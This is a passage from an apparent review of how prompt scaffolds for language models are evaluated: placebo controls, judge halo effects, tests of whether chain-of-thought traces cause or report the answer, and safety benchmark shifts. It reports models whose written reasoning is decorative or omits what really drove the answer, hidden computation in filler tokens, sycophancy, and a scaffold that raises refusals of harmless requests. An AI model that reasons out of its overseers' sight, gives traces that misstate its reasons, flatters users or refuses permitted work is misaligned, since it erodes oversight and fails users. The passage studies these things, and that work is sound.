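The ratio doesn't mean that labels produced 71% of the genuine scores. If labels always added 10 points, adding them to ordinary outputs would have raised the average from 4.62 to 14.62, but the labels-only outputs averaged 9.11. Labels may add fewer points when the judge has a program to look at, or the models may not have repeated all of them. İşcan argues that the halo is large enough to create an apparent content effect. That is plausible, but a direct test would remove the labels from genuine outputs and have the judge score them again.

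A sentinel is easy to make. For the stakeholder prompt, an evaluator could submit the four headings with a stock phrase under each and no advice about the user's question. Any points this response received for resisting flattery would be undeserved.

### What the unit tests left unresolved

İşcan's comparison used unit tests instead of a judge, but it still relied on a parser to extract the required function from each reply. A reply with no extractable function failed. The output instructions in the labels-only scaffold may have helped the very small model put its code where the parser could find it. Without a scaffold, the model's first answer passed on 5.5% of problems, against 37.2% with the full scaffold. İşcan recommends sorting the failures into syntax errors, extraction failures, wrong function names and so on, but has not yet included that analysis. Some of the 22-point gain could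 therefore be format compliance.

The best-of-eight results also overstate what a user would get, because someone has to recognise the correct attempt. İşcan had the very small model choose among its own eight attempts using the Popperian rubric. Its choice was correct 25.6% of the time, compared with 24.9% for a random choice. Keeping the first answer would have been better, at 37.2%. For single answers, İşcan tested only the full scaffold and no scaffold, so we don't know whether the labels-only version or the placebo would match the 37.2%.

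The numbered procedure produced large gains in the judge's scores, but the unit tests never covered it without the formula and the other additions. If the procedure helps and the additions do harm, testing only the full scaffold would hide the procedure's benefit. To isolate the effect of Popperian vocabulary, İşcan suggests writing the same procedure in ordinary words or putting different instructions under the same headings.

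*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested the effect of wording by rewriting a statement of values that favoured openness as rules, as desired outcomes and as virtues, keeping the same commitments and three-bullet format. The agents' score on a held-out measure fell from 571,927 to between 559,659 and 566,676. With a statement that favoured conservation, the score was 511,544. Changing the values therefore lowered the score about five times as much as the most damaging rewording. However, all the rewritten versions were longer than the original, so wording and length changed together.

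### Giving the model evidence from a real test

The Popperian scaffold told the model to criticise its programs but gave it no results from running them. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) later gave such results to three small coding models. The study used 290 problem-model pairs in which all eight earlier attempts had failed the public tests. Each condition allowed the same number of new attempts, and success required passing both the public tests and hidden ones.

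| What the model received | Combinations solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| The original problem only | 26 |

The generic bullet points were a placebo with the same template and number of bullets as the facts. The models solved 15 more combinations with the facts than with the placebo (corrected p = 0.0041), so the facts' content seems to have mattered. Yet the models did just as well when they tried again without seeing the failed program. İşcan suggests that the facts undid the harm of showing a model its own bad code. A developer's conclusion about whether feedback works would therefore have depended on which of these two comparisons they ran. The content result is also less secure than its p-value suggests, because it changed direction in a small separate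 sample.

### Placebos and missing knowledge

Studies in other fields have found similarly small differences in results between scaffolds with their content intact and suitable controls. *Beyond Direct Gains*, by He, Dai and colleagues, tested hints about mathematical concepts on 2,000 undergraduate problems, each in three randomised versions. The five conditions were no scaffold, a format-only scaffold, a helpful concept, a misleading concept and a wrong fact. The format-only scaffold adds a block shaped like a hint but without the helpful concept, which separates the effect of the block from that of the hint. The three versions of each problem show whether a gain holds across variants or appears on only one wording.

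Across nine settings, the helpful concepts beat the format-only scaffold by an average of 1.22 points. Most settings showed a modest improvement. He and colleagues are right not to treat the 1.22 points as a pure estimate of the effect of meaning, because a helpful concept probably also differs from the format-only text in its wording and in how much mathematics it mentions.

Many developers package instructions for agents as "skills", reusable documents that an agent can load for a task. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared data-science skills with a placebo, a document of equal length about office supplies. The pass rate was 67.5% with the skills, 66.9% with the placebo and 68.3% with neither document. The difference between the skills and the placebo could plausibly be from −2.2 to 3.4 percentage points.

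A small average effect can hide causes that differ between models. In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a study of web-development skills, Claude Sonnet's score fell by 4.2 points when it received a skill. It fell by 3.3 points when the model received an irrelevant document of the same length, so the skill's content accounted for only 0.9 points of the loss. For two other models, the irrelevant document lowered scores only slightly, and the loss came from the skill's content. A developer could help Sonnet by shortening the document, but would have to change its advice to help the other two.

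Content matters much more when it supplies something the model doesn't know. *SkillCenter* (2026) found that skills retrieved by keyword never beat an irrelevant placebo. The study then used tasks that depended on conventions found in only one skill. Supplying that skill made a decisive difference, but only for models that didn't already know the conventions.

*PROMPT* (2026) provides an even clearer case, in a task where models had to identify the orientation of a letter E. The full prompt, which contained a decoding rule, reached 98.6% accuracy. A prompt with the same structure but no rule reached 50.1%, and a plain prompt reached 74.8%. The structure alone therefore lowered accuracy by 24.7 points relative to the plain prompt, and adding the rule raised it by 48.5, for a net gain of 23.8. A stripped-down scaffold, then, isn't always a neutral baseline. A developer who compared only the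 full and stripped-down prompts would have overstated the benefit of the whole scaffold by about a factor of two.

The large gains in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) may have a similar explanation. Skills raised success by 26.7 to 36.0 points for GPT-5.5 and by 18.0 to 26.0 points for DeepSeek V4-Flash, with fixed programs checking the results. The skills came from a benchmark of expert-written documents, but the gains were measured against having no skill, so they don't separate the effect of the knowledge in the documents from the effect of their structure.

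The stakeholder prompt contains almost nothing a model doesn't already know, so its content could help only by making the model act on that knowledge. The Popperian scaffold's content would have had to help in the same way, and it made no detectable difference.

### What misleading and false hints add

A helpful hint can raise accuracy because the model uses its content, or because any hint prompts the model to work more carefully. Testing a misleading hint, such as a plausible concept that doesn't apply, helps distinguish these explanations. If it raises accuracy as much as a helpful hint, the content is probably not responsible. If it lowers accuracy, the model is using the content but failing to notice that it doesn't fit. A hint that states a wrong fact tests something different, since the model could reject it by checking it against what it knows. A good scaffold would improve accuracy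 when its content is right without reducing it much when the content is wrong.

Evaluators shouldn't report the gap between good and bad hints as the benefit of the good ones. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) gave vision models correct or swapped hints about the roles of objects in an image. Qwen3's accuracy was 4.95 points higher with correct hints than with swapped ones. But compared with no hint, correct hints lowered its accuracy by 0.72 points and swapped hints lowered it by 5.66. The gap therefore came from the harm done by swapped hints, since correct hints didn't raise accuracy. A model from NVIDIA gained more, partly because it gave fewer answers in an invalid format when it had hints.

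*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) found the reverse pattern using matched pairs of useful and "toxic" skills for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. An agent succeeded on 23.0% of attempts with no skill, 40.0% with useful skills and 20.0% with toxic ones. The improvement apparently came mostly from the useful content, although the study reports no uncertainty estimates for these figures.

Even that conclusion needs some caution without a neutral placebo. Suppose, for illustration, that adding any skill, whatever its content, raises the score by 8 points. The toxic content would then have lowered the score by 11 points instead of 3, and the useful content would have raised it by 9 instead of 17. A misleading condition is therefore most informative when the experiment also includes a format-only condition.

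A misleading version of the stakeholder prompt could keep the headings but tell the model to check whether its advice is supportive enough. If the judge's flattery scores rose as much as with the original prompt, the increase would not depend on the direction of the instruction. If the model's verdicts moved toward what users hoped to hear, the instruction would at least be affecting the model's behaviour.

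### An alignment scaffold on fixed models

Researchers have seldom used these controls for alignment scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a comparison with 62,808 primary records, cannot separate the effect of a scaffold's architecture from that of its internal prompts. In a smaller study, reported in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues changed only each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

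The plain prompt asked for a direct answer. The other three prompts told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, or to make its answer easier to check by stating its uncertainty and assumptions and suggesting ways to verify the answer. Three models answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under all four prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve questions left out information the model needed. The other three were decoys that already contained the necessary details, so a model that asked for clarification there would be following a template.

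Two outside coders scored every transcript from 0 to 2 on whether the model clarified the request, let the user steer the process and helped the user verify the answer. They saw the transcripts in random order without the system prompts. When they disagreed, the lower score counted. The table shows the average verification scores on the incomplete questions.

| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
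|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The checking prompt moved all 12 of Claude's answers to the maximum verification score, while the clarification and planning prompts didn't raise the score at all. Those two prompts were also structured, so they partly served as placebo controls. Structure in general can't explain the gain, and the specific request must have mattered. But the checking prompt asked for almost exactly what the coders scored, so the result shows that Claude followed the request, not that the stated uncertainties were accurate or that users could check the answers any better.

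Blinding the coders was worthwhile but probably incomplete, because they could tell which prompt produced a reply if it had lines for confidence, assumptions and verification. The reported agreement between coders also makes the scoring look more reliable than it was, because after a first round they discussed difficult cases, tightened the definitions and scored the same transcripts again.

Claude's average clarification score fell from 0.58 on incomplete questions to 0.25 on decoys, so it asked for less clarification when it needed less. Its average verification score barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.75. Vishwarupe and colleagues interpret this as a learned disposition to support verification. But the averages combine all four prompts, and Claude's verification scores were low without the checking prompt. The decoy average would be 0.75 if the three answers under the checking prompt scored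 2 and the other nine averaged 0.33. A simpler explanation is that Claude added verification material whenever the prompt asked for it. The researchers had said that a rigid template would keep triggering its behaviour on decoys.

The material may still be useful, because a patient who asks a complete question about medication may benefit from knowing how to check the answer. The decoys are a good control for unnecessary clarification but a weaker one for unnecessary verification.

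GPT-4o's unchanged score of 0.33 is harder to explain. The researchers call it saturated, although it is near the bottom of the scale. In an illustrative conversation elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o follows the checking prompt and its reply receives the full 2 points. One would want to rule out a fault in how the study delivered the prompt before concluding that the scaffold doesn't work on GPT-4o. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, although the differences between its four conditions weren't statistically significant (p = 0.063). With 12 questions per condition, the study provides stronger evidence that one scaffold can affect models differently than it does for the size of those differences.

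### When the scaffold names what the rubric counts

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested a scaffold that closely resembles the stakeholder prompt. It makes a model identify a protagonist, list the stakeholders, follow the consequences, state what is uncertain and only then commit to a decision. They compared it with "think step by step" on 100 everyday dilemmas, using four models. A model judge counted the stakeholders and the expressions of uncertainty in each reply.

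With the step-by-step prompt, 15% to 31% of replies named at most one stakeholder, and 50% to 72% expressed no uncertainty. With the scaffold, the first range fell to 0%–1.2% and the second to 0.8%–24.5%. The improvement is large, but the judge counted the same things that the scaffold prompted the model to include. The first restaurant reply, with its four stakeholders and "moderate" uncertainty, would pass both tests.

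To rule out extra length as the cause, Cooper and Velásquez compared the scaffold with a wordier step-by-step prompt given a similar budget. The wordier prompt also told the model to explore every relevant perspective and express uncertainty, so it was closer to a plain-language version of the scaffold than to a placebo. Three of the four models still identified more stakeholders with the scaffold. On the two Claude models, though, only 0% and 4% of replies expressed no uncertainty with the wordier prompt, compared with 20% to 25% with the scaffold. When they adjusted for length, the scaffold's advantage over the original step-by-step prompt almost disappeared on those two models.

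They also removed the scaffold's five instructions one at a time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the stakeholder instruction, the model named fewer stakeholders but expressed about as much uncertainty. Without the uncertainty instruction, it expressed much less uncertainty. This is good causal evidence that each instruction produces its own kind of text. Because the outcome measure was a count, the ablation can only show how much of that text the model produced.

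Tests of behaviour were less informative because the models had almost no room to improve. Sycophancy was near zero under both prompts on an older test, and no model took the harmful action in any of 48 runs of two simulated workplace scenarios. In a check with ten prompts per condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user in 80% of its replies to open-ended questions with the step-by-step prompt and 30% with the scaffold. The rate of overly indirect replies was 80% with the step-by-step prompt and 100% with the scaffold. Haiku scored its own replies, and the check had no placebo.

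The refusal results were more useful because the researchers tested both harmful and harmless requests. The scaffold made GPT-5.4-nano more cautious in general, raising its refusal rate from 51% to 68% on harmful requests and from 13.6% to 23.6% on harmless ones.

### What can take the place of unit tests

Evaluators can sometimes compare a model's verdicts with people's, as *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) did for several ways of prompting moral reasoning. On ETHICS, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time with a plain prompt. A planning prompt raised this to 96.0%, but a value-based prompt lowered it to 89.3% and a self-correction prompt lowered it to 89.9%. A thought-experiment prompt reached 90.0% while using over 100 times as many tokens as the plain one. Longer moral reasoning can evidently reduce agreement with human labels, and a rubric that rewards the reasoning might not detect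 this. Such labels work best where people largely agree, and they don't show whether the model reached its verdict for a good reason.

For advice, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose checking whether the final output respects constraints that the user never stated. The evaluator writes down these constraints before the test. In a version of the restaurant case, for instance, the user's attached documents could show that the lease ends in four months. Good advice would have to take that into account, whatever headings it used. The evaluator should score the recommended plan, not just whether the reply mentions the lease, because otherwise the check becomes another rubric for wording.

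Their other proposals measure the person as well as the model. One compares users' confidence in the answers with how often the answers are correct, which would show whether stating uncertainty helps users. This comparison still requires some questions with known answers. Another counts how often the user and the system each have to correct a misunderstanding. That count could mislead, because a user who trusts a tidy reply may not notice the mistake.

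When an evaluation has to use a judge, removing the scaffold's visible traces makes the comparison fairer. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested a scaffold for human writers and stripped the formatting from their essays before a model judge scored them. The scaffolded writers did slightly better, by 0.29 standard deviations, and were still 0.21 ahead on a second task that both groups wrote without the scaffold. People can carry a habit into the next task, but a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the second task has no direct equivalent for the stakeholder prompt. An evaluator could still apply the stripping step by removing the headings and the flattery statement from every reply and asking the judge to score the remaining advice.

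## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A scaffold usually changes the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that a model writes before it answers. The stakeholder prompt has the model write notes on stakeholders, uncertainty and flattery before its verdict so that the notes can shape the verdict. But a model could write excellent notes and still reach the verdict it would have reached without them.

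An evaluator can make three different claims about a trace, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the restaurant example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is well written | The notes consider the brother and name a specific uncertainty | A rubric score |
| The trace causes the answer | Different notes would have led to a different verdict | The verdict after someone edits the notes |
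| The trace reports the real cause | The verdict came from the reasons in the notes and not from the user's stated hopes | The verdict after someone changes the hopes, compared with what the notes mention |

A rubric on reasoning quality measures only the first claim. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how either of the other two can be true without the other, since a trace can fit the answer perfectly without causing it, or cause it while leaving out information that mattered.

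*MoReBench* reports a correlation of 0.472 between its rubric scores for traces and its scores for final responses, and interprets this as a sign that the traces are moderately faithful. But a capable model might write good traces and good responses without either causing the other, so the correlation doesn't show that the written reasoning produces the answer.

### How the tests work

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed traces in four ways and recorded whether the answer changed.

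The first test cuts the trace short and has the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same, the model didn't need the rest of the trace to reach it. The second inserts an error into the trace and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to match the error, that suggests the model used the altered step. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the error or corrected it.

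A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. If it changes, it either depended on the wording or was already unstable. The fourth test replaces the trace with filler, such as a row of dots. If the model does better with filler than with no trace, something other than the trace's content is helping, perhaps the extra computation that the added text allows. Other researchers have added a fifth test, which substitutes a trace that has the right form but comes from another problem. If the model does as well with that trace as with its own, it doesn't need the original trace's content.

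Suppose that the stakeholder prompt produces these notes about the restaurant:

> **Stakeholders:** you and your brother, who could not repay you if the restaurant closed. **Uncertainty:** I have not seen the lease or the accounts. **Flattery check:** I would give the same advice to someone who hoped to hear no.

The evaluator removes the verdict, gives the notes back to the model and asks for a verdict 100 times, then does the same with each altered version. The results below are invented.

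| Text before the verdict | Verdicts against investing everything |
|---|---|
| Original notes | 90 |
| Paraphrased notes | 89 |
| Stakeholder line only | 89 |
| Notes with "could not repay you" changed to "has guaranteed to repay you" | 41 |
| Dots of the same length | 61 |
| Notes about another user's plan to adopt a dog | 60 |
| No notes | 60 |

The stakeholder line clearly affects the verdict. The dots and the notes about the dog work no better than an empty space, so neither length nor headings explain the benefit. The other two lines have no measurable effect, so a rubric point for the flattery check would reward text that doesn't change the advice. One question and one set of notes can't show that any of this holds in general, so a real test would use many of both.

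### The first experiments

The earlier *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) corrupted the worked examples in a prompt rather than the model's own trace. One example asked how many chocolates two sisters had left. The corrupted solution subtracted one sister's chocolates from the other's instead of adding them, then reached the correct total through invalid steps.

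In one paper's tests on school mathematics problems, an older OpenAI model scored 15.4% with no worked reasoning in the examples, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning therefore kept about 73% of the gain over the 15.4% baseline. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, over 80–90% of the performance, because it compares raw scores. Relevance mattered more than validity, since examples whose reasoning had nothing to do with their questions lowered the score to 11.0%. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reported a similar result on a broader set of tasks.

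These studies don't show that a model can answer correctly without valid reasoning. Wang and colleagues read the traces that the model wrote after seeing invalid examples, and almost all the traces with a correct answer reached it by valid steps. The model seems to have taken the kind of text to write from the examples and supplied the logic itself.

Lanham and colleagues then tested the model's own traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the trace more than answers to any other set except algebra, yet writing the trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a trace can change many answers without improving accuracy much. Paraphrasing the trace made little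 difference, and replacing it with filler brought no gain.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler can, in principle, improve a model's answers. They trained a very small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It was always correct with dots before the answer and failed without them. A model performs calculations at every position in a text, so each dot gives it somewhere to check another pair of items. But the model learned to use the dots only after training on solutions that split the problem into parts it could work on in parallel, and ordinary step-by-step solutions weren't enough.

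### When the trace matters

Recent tests mostly support Lanham and colleagues' finding that a trace matters more when the model can't easily answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted one error into traces that had led to correct answers. The error led Gemma 2 9B, a small model, to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The type of error explained little of the difference between tasks. Numerical errors, which rarely mattered in school mathematics, led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

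A model working on a hard problem might go wrong after any interruption. But the inserted wording reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, so the errors themselves probably had an effect. Jia and Mu also conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker. A judge classified whether the model had silently ignored the error or had noticed and corrected it, and the share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave the judge.

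Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut traces short and also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On general-knowledge questions, both methods could often identify the answer near the start of the trace, long before a model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved as the trace went on. Stopping the model as soon as a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

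*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that models differ widely in how often individual reasoning steps are necessary. The rate was below 18% in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. On school mathematics, it was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Low rates are hard to interpret because a strong model can often fill in one missing step from the others, so a trace can be useful as a whole even if no single step is essential.

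There is particular reason to doubt that self-checks in a scaffold like the stakeholder prompt affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated that about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces had almost no effect on the answer, and found that self-verification steps can be among them. Advice on a familiar kind of decision may also be an easy task, in the sense that the verdict is largely settled before the flattery check begins.

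### A scaffold can work without its trace

A scaffold may lead the model to write something useful and then use it, or its instructions may change the answer directly, with the written trace as a by-product. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) may have found both effects. It tested a structured reasoning procedure on questions accompanied by documents that could be wrong. Inserting a mistake into Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64.1%. In three Claude models, the same kind of mistake changed accuracy by between a 3% gain and a 7% loss, yet the procedure still improved their accuracy on misleading documents.

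The Claude models may have benefited directly from the instructions, or they may have read the mistake and corrected it. The study reports no paired significance tests for those models, so even the absence of an effect is uncertain.

In the restaurant example, the model advised against investing everything 60 times in 100 when the evaluator removed its notes but kept the stakeholder prompt. Suppose removing the prompt as well lowered this to 45. The prompt's direct effect would then be 15 points, and the notes would add another 30. This division is approximate, because the notes might work differently without the prompt, but a developer could use it to judge whether users need to wait for the notes.

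### How the tests can mislead

The most serious fault is leaving the answer in the trace. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the final third of worked solutions and asked Qwen 2.5-3B for the answer. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning. Testing only the original solutions would have suggested that the important calculation happened near the end, although the model was mostly copying the last line.

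Garcia found that this tendency was weaker in larger models. Given correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually gave the wrong answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so only about 1% of the time. But newer models of that size still have the problem. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the answer inside traces by Qwen3 models, which could still consult the source documents. Replacing the answer made 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, while deleting a step did so for 5% to 16%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 39.9% and 5.4%. An evaluator of the stakeholder prompt should therefore remove the verdict line and any earlier draft of the verdict before editing the notes.

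Garcia also recommends asking the question with no trace at all. If the model does equally well, its accuracy after an edit can't show which steps matter. Edits can also cause format failures. In the document study, cutting Gemini's trace short lowered accuracy to 32.6%, below the 44.7% average without the procedure, probably because the model could no longer reach the marker that introduced its final answer.

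Even a clean edit may exaggerate how much the model relied on a step the first time, because the model can read the altered text and adjust its answer to match. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching, which replaces the model's internal values at a step with values from another run and leaves the text unchanged. On lookup puzzles with two to six steps, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases after text edits and 76.9% after patching. They regard the text-edit result as an upper bound on how much the model relied on the step. But some of the gap may come from the limits of patching, since patching the underlying fact in the question worked only 83% of the time.

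Harder problems usually make a model depend more on what it writes, but the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, is an exception. Its success rate for patching fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones.

### Dots and other people's mazes

Filler text now helps some models that had no special training to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. When the researchers copied the internal values at the filler from one problem into another, the answer to the second problem changed in 34.7% of cases. The models were therefore using what they had calculated at the filler.

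The effect of filler varies widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication, but several models did not improve. In one test with another model, the gain remained when the filler positions had no access to the question, so extra calculation may not be the only cause.

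A scaffold that makes a model write more before answering could raise its accuracy even if the extra text is irrelevant. A placebo scaffold partly controls for this. Filler of the same length is a stricter control, although some filler disrupts the model's output format.

Researchers have also trained small models on traces from other problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in which a program could check every step of a trace. On one set of mazes, models trained without traces solved 10.0% and those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. Models trained on traces from other mazes solved 83.3%, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. On a different kind of maze, a model trained on correct traces solved 62.1%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%.

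A later experiment by a team that included two of the same researchers limits that conclusion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic word problems, and the table gives accuracy on the longest problems the models were trained on.

| Traces used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% |
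| None | 24.7% |
| From other problems | 19.9% |

Traces from other problems were slightly worse than none, so the maze result doesn't hold for every task. Scrambled traces helped a great deal, even though no reader could follow their opening sentences and none passed the checks. The first claim, that the trace is well written, is therefore false for these traces, although they helped the model. The scrambled part kept the right names and numbers, which may be why it helped.

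The model trained only on correct traces is more worrying for rubric users. On problems harder than any in its training, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no format or arithmetic errors, and the error was visible only by comparing the trace with the problem. A judge checking for coherence could easily have given them full marks.

Both experiments trained very small models from scratch, so we can't infer from them how often a current commercial model's traces are irrelevant. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested existing models instead, replacing one late step in a finished trace with a step from another problem. This caused no measurable loss of accuracy on most benchmarks, while replacing other steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points. On a logic benchmark where the steps depend closely on one another, the loss was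 8.8 points.

### Whether the trace reports the real cause

A trace can affect the answer and still omit something that influenced both. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. In earlier tests that Brauer and colleagues review, the rate at which reasoning models mentioned such hints was often below 20%, but it was much higher in some settings.

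*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It replaces traces that failed the hint test with an ellipsis. If the answer then changes, the trace was helping to produce it. This is a fair defence of the second claim but a weaker one of the third. The restaurant notes could be essential to the verdict and still omit that the user's hopes had influenced them.

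Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, showed that a probe could predict whether a model would use a tool, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. They then altered the model's internal activity to favour the opposite decision. This changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often gave reasons for the new decision. Those reasons can't have been the whole cause of the change, because the researchers had produced it by altering the model's internal activity.

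*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that sycophantic traces and sycophantic answers nearly always occur together. The average gap between their rates was 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges and 0.77 in longer conversations. The study calls this faithfulness, but pressure from the user could cause both the trace and the answer. The association may also not hold when a scaffold dictates part of the trace, as the flattery check does.

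A better test for the stakeholder prompt would use the notes to predict behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a second model a question, the first model's answer and its trace, and has it predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The trace is informative if it improves the prediction. Here the second question would come from a user with the opposite hopes, and the notes imply that this user would get the same advice.

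### Good reasoning behind a decorative trace

A model may reason well internally even when its written trace contributes nothing to the answer. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values of a calculation, with 82% to 94% accuracy, from the model's internal activity at meaningless filler text, so the model had worked through steps that the text didn't show. Puduppully and colleagues likewise accept that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. A failed test of the trace therefore can't show that a model lacks an ability.

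The objection defends the model's ability better than it defends the developer's evidence for that ability. If the model gives equally good advice when a row of dots replaces its notes, the quality of the notes can't explain the advice, and a high rubric score for the notes doesn't measure the quality of the hidden reasoning. To show that the model avoids flattering the user, the developer would need to test the advice itself, for example by checking whether it stays the same when the user hopes for the opposite answer. If the model passes with and without the notes, it has the ability and doesn't need the notes to use it.

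Hidden reasoning also has limits. Pfau and colleagues point out that filler suits calculations a model can do in parallel, not long chains in which each step depends on the last. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler brought much smaller gains than ordinary written reasoning on the same problems. To find out whether the stakeholder notes can help, an evaluator should therefore include difficult cases, such as one that requires the model to combine the lease, a loan agreement and six months of accounts.

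Passing a causal test doesn't prove that the reasoning is good either. The errors that Jia and Mu inserted changed the answer precisely when the model relied on its written reasoning. A scaffold that makes a model follow its notes more closely will help if the notes are right, but a mistaken note about the brother's finances would then harm the advice more.

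## How question format changes measured safety

An evaluator who tests a model's advice instead of its notes must still choose how to ask for it. The restaurant question could end with "What do you think?" or with two options, "go ahead" and "don't invest everything". Options make the answer easy to score, but they also reveal which answer the user hopes for and exclude answers such as "put in half". A scaffold can make the same change by accident. For example, the stakeholder prompt asks for a one-line verdict, which turns an open question into something close to a forced choice.

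*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, measured how safety scores change when a scaffold alters the question a model receives and when the evaluator changes the question's format. Gringras published a draft in February 2026 and a revision in October that corrects several figures and withdraws one of the draft's main conclusions.

### Three scaffolds on four benchmarks

Gringras tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered 2,617 benchmark questions in four ways. With direct prompting, the model received the question and answered it. A ReAct scaffold let it alternate between reasoning and using tools (a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt). In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the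 first copy could then revise it once. A map-reduce scaffold split the question into sub-questions, had the model answer each one separately, and combined the results.

The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and a refusal test that combines XSTest and OR-Bench. In the sycophancy test, users describe themselves and their views before asking the model for its opinion. The refusal test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that look harmful. The first three tests are multiple-choice, so a program compared the chosen option with an answer key. Gemini 3 Flash judged the replies to the refusal test after a cleaning step meant to remove traces of the scaffolds.

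Gringras analyzed 60,112 of the experiment's 62,808 records. The 2,696 excluded records included 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from an older Gemini model by mistake. Answers were safe 75.9% of the time with direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with direct prompting, map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the loss is still 5.6 points when Opus is left out.

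Before collecting the data, Gringras set 2 percentage points as the limit for a negligible difference. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both stayed within that limit on average, but not on every benchmark. The table shows the change from direct prompting, in percentage points, on questions with a valid result in both conditions.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
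| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

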